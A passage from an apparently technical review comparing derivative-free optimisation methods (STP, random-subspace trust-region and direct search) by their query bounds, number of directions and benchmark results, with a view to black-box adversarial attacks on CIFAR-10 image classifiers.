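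Sampling that close requires accurate scores. In their analysis, the better bound applies only while the gradient is longer than a threshold that grows with $\sqrt n$ and with the square root of the error in the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image with $M=1$ and losses rounded to three decimals, their formula gives a threshold of at least 2.5, so the theory would offer no guarantee in the example above, where the gradient has length 1.

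Chaudhry and Scheinberg also prove that trust-region methods in random subspaces match the best known bounds for any derivative-free method. Their method draws orthogonal subspace directions uniformly at random and samples new points at each iteration. The bound is of order $pn/\epsilon^2$ with $p$ fixed in advance, which is the same dependence on $n$ as for STP and one-direction finite differences. Earlier bounds for trust-region methods were worse by a factor of $n$.

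That factor came partly from the scaling of the random matrices in Cartis and Roberts's earlier analysis, whose columns have length about $\sqrt{n/p}$. With ten directions on a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 1 in subspace coordinates would move the image by about 17.5, and curvature in those coordinates would be about 307 times as large. This larger curvature weakened the bound. In their 2026 note, Cartis and Roberts divide the matrix by $\sqrt n$ and recover $pn/\epsilon^2$ with the same algorithm and proof. The rescaling does not change which subspaces the method draws.

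Quadratic models gain less from random subspaces in theory. Cartis and Roberts consider a stricter goal, which also rules out points where the loss curves sharply downwards in some direction. To reach it, a full-space method needs on the order of $n^5/\epsilon^3$ evaluations, compared with $p^3n^3/\epsilon^3$ in random subspaces. However, the proof requires $p$ to be at least of order $(r\log r)/\epsilon$, where $r$ is the rank of the curvature matrix. The subspace bound is better only if this minimum is far below $n^{2/3}$, which is 211 for a CIFAR-10 image. Ignoring constants, a target of $\epsilon=0.1$ would require a rank well below ten.

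None of these bounds can predict the outcome of an attack with a few thousand queries. For $n=3{,}072$, $M=1$ and a starting loss 1 above its minimum, the bound for reaching a gradient of length 0.1 is about 676,000 queries with ten directions and 1.9 million with STP, even with ideal steps. An attack may succeed long before the gradient is that small.

### How many directions to use

The ideal-step calculation favours ten directions over one, but Hare, Roberts and Royer (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Expected decrease for derivative-free algorithms using random subspaces*. They calculate the expected decrease per evaluation for a linear function with a randomly oriented gradient when every method takes a step of the same length.

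Their direct search tries $p$ orthogonal directions both ways and takes the best, which costs $2p$ queries. Their model-based method measures $p$ slopes and tests one step, which costs $p+1$. With one direction, the model-based method needs only 1.5 queries on average, because half the time the point it used to measure the slope is also the point it wants to test. For large $n$, their formulas give the following decreases per query, in units of the step length times $\|g\|/\sqrt n$:

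| Directions | Direct search | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The linear model and direct search both make the most progress per query when they use one direction per step. With ten directions, the linear model makes about half as much progress per query, and direct search makes less than a quarter as much. The linear model loses less because it combines the slopes along all ten directions into one step, while direct search uses only the steepest direction.

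The two calculations disagree because they treat the step length differently. At a fixed step length, the linear model's decrease grows roughly with $\sqrt p$, while the number of queries grows with $p$. With ideal steps, the step length also grows with $\sqrt p$, because a better gradient estimate justifies a longer step, so the decrease grows in proportion to $p$.

The step length determines which result applies. Take a CIFAR-10 image with $\|g\|=M=1$ again. At a step length of 0.005, the average guaranteed decrease per query is 0.000040 with one direction and 0.000024 with ten. At a length of 0.05, it is 0.00014 with ten directions, while a step along one direction guarantees no decrease on average. Hare and colleagues justify using a linear function on the grounds that derivative-free methods usually shrink their steps towards zero. An attack with a small query budget may stop well before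 that, so the case for using one direction is weaker there than in a long minimisation.

Their result agrees with earlier tests of direct search, in which one-dimensional subspaces did best. The evidence for model-based methods is less clear. Hare and colleagues note that linear models worked well in very small subspaces, but an earlier method with quadratic models seemed to need larger ones. Their analysis does not cover quadratic models or the reuse of old points, both of which could favour larger subspaces.

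They also suggest why deterministic direct search often does better than its worst-case bound. If the search tries opposite directions in pairs and accepts the first improvement, it needs 1.5 queries on average to find one on a linear function, even if its full set contains all $2n$ directions. The large number of queries in a complete round matters only when the search has to finish the round.

An attacker limited by time may prefer more directions. Hare and colleagues show that if a graphics processor can evaluate $c$ images at once, direct search makes the most progress per batch with $c/2$ directions, enough to fill the batch with opposite pairs. For linear models, $c$ directions did best in their numerical checks. An attacker who pays for each image would still favour the number of directions that uses the fewest queries.

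### Benchmarks outside attacks

Royer's Toulouse talk includes performance profiles for seven direct-search methods on standard optimisation problems of medium and large size. Two are deterministic, with $n+1$ and $2n$ directions. The others are STP, probabilistic direct search and three subspace versions, which each draw one random direction but from different distributions. The profiles support Royer's point that random subspaces help on such problems, but the talk gives no numerical values for the curves, so the size of any difference between STP and the subspace methods is hard to judge.

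The profiles also leave out finite-difference and trust-region methods. They can still be used to compare rules for setting the step, since STP and the one-dimensional subspace methods differ mainly in whether the step adapts to the last result.

A comparison from reinforcement learning comes closer to covering all three families, at least in name. El Bakkali El Kadi and Saadi describe tests on simulated robots in which STP with momentum outperformed augmented random search (a finite-difference method) and trust region policy optimisation in four environments, and was competitive in a fifth, harder one. However, trust region policy optimisation uses estimated policy gradients and limits how much each update changes the robot's behaviour, whereas the trust-region methods an attacker would use fit a local model to a few function values. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how those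 methods would perform.

Standard benchmarks may not predict attack performance, for several reasons. The horizontal axis of Royer's profiles extends to 32 times the fastest solver's budget. If the fastest solver needed 3,000 evaluations, one that needed 96,000 would still count as successful, although many attacks would have run out of queries long before then. Standard tests also reward an accurate minimum, whereas an attack can stop as soon as the label changes. Most of their problems also have no perturbation bound or neighbouring pixels to move together, so they cannot test the block-shaped moves that helped in attacks on images.

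The benefit of an adaptive step is more likely to carry over because it does not depend on finding an accurate minimum. With a fixed step a sixteenth of the ideal length, STP would make only 12% of the guaranteed progress. A search that doubles its step after each success would soon correct the error.
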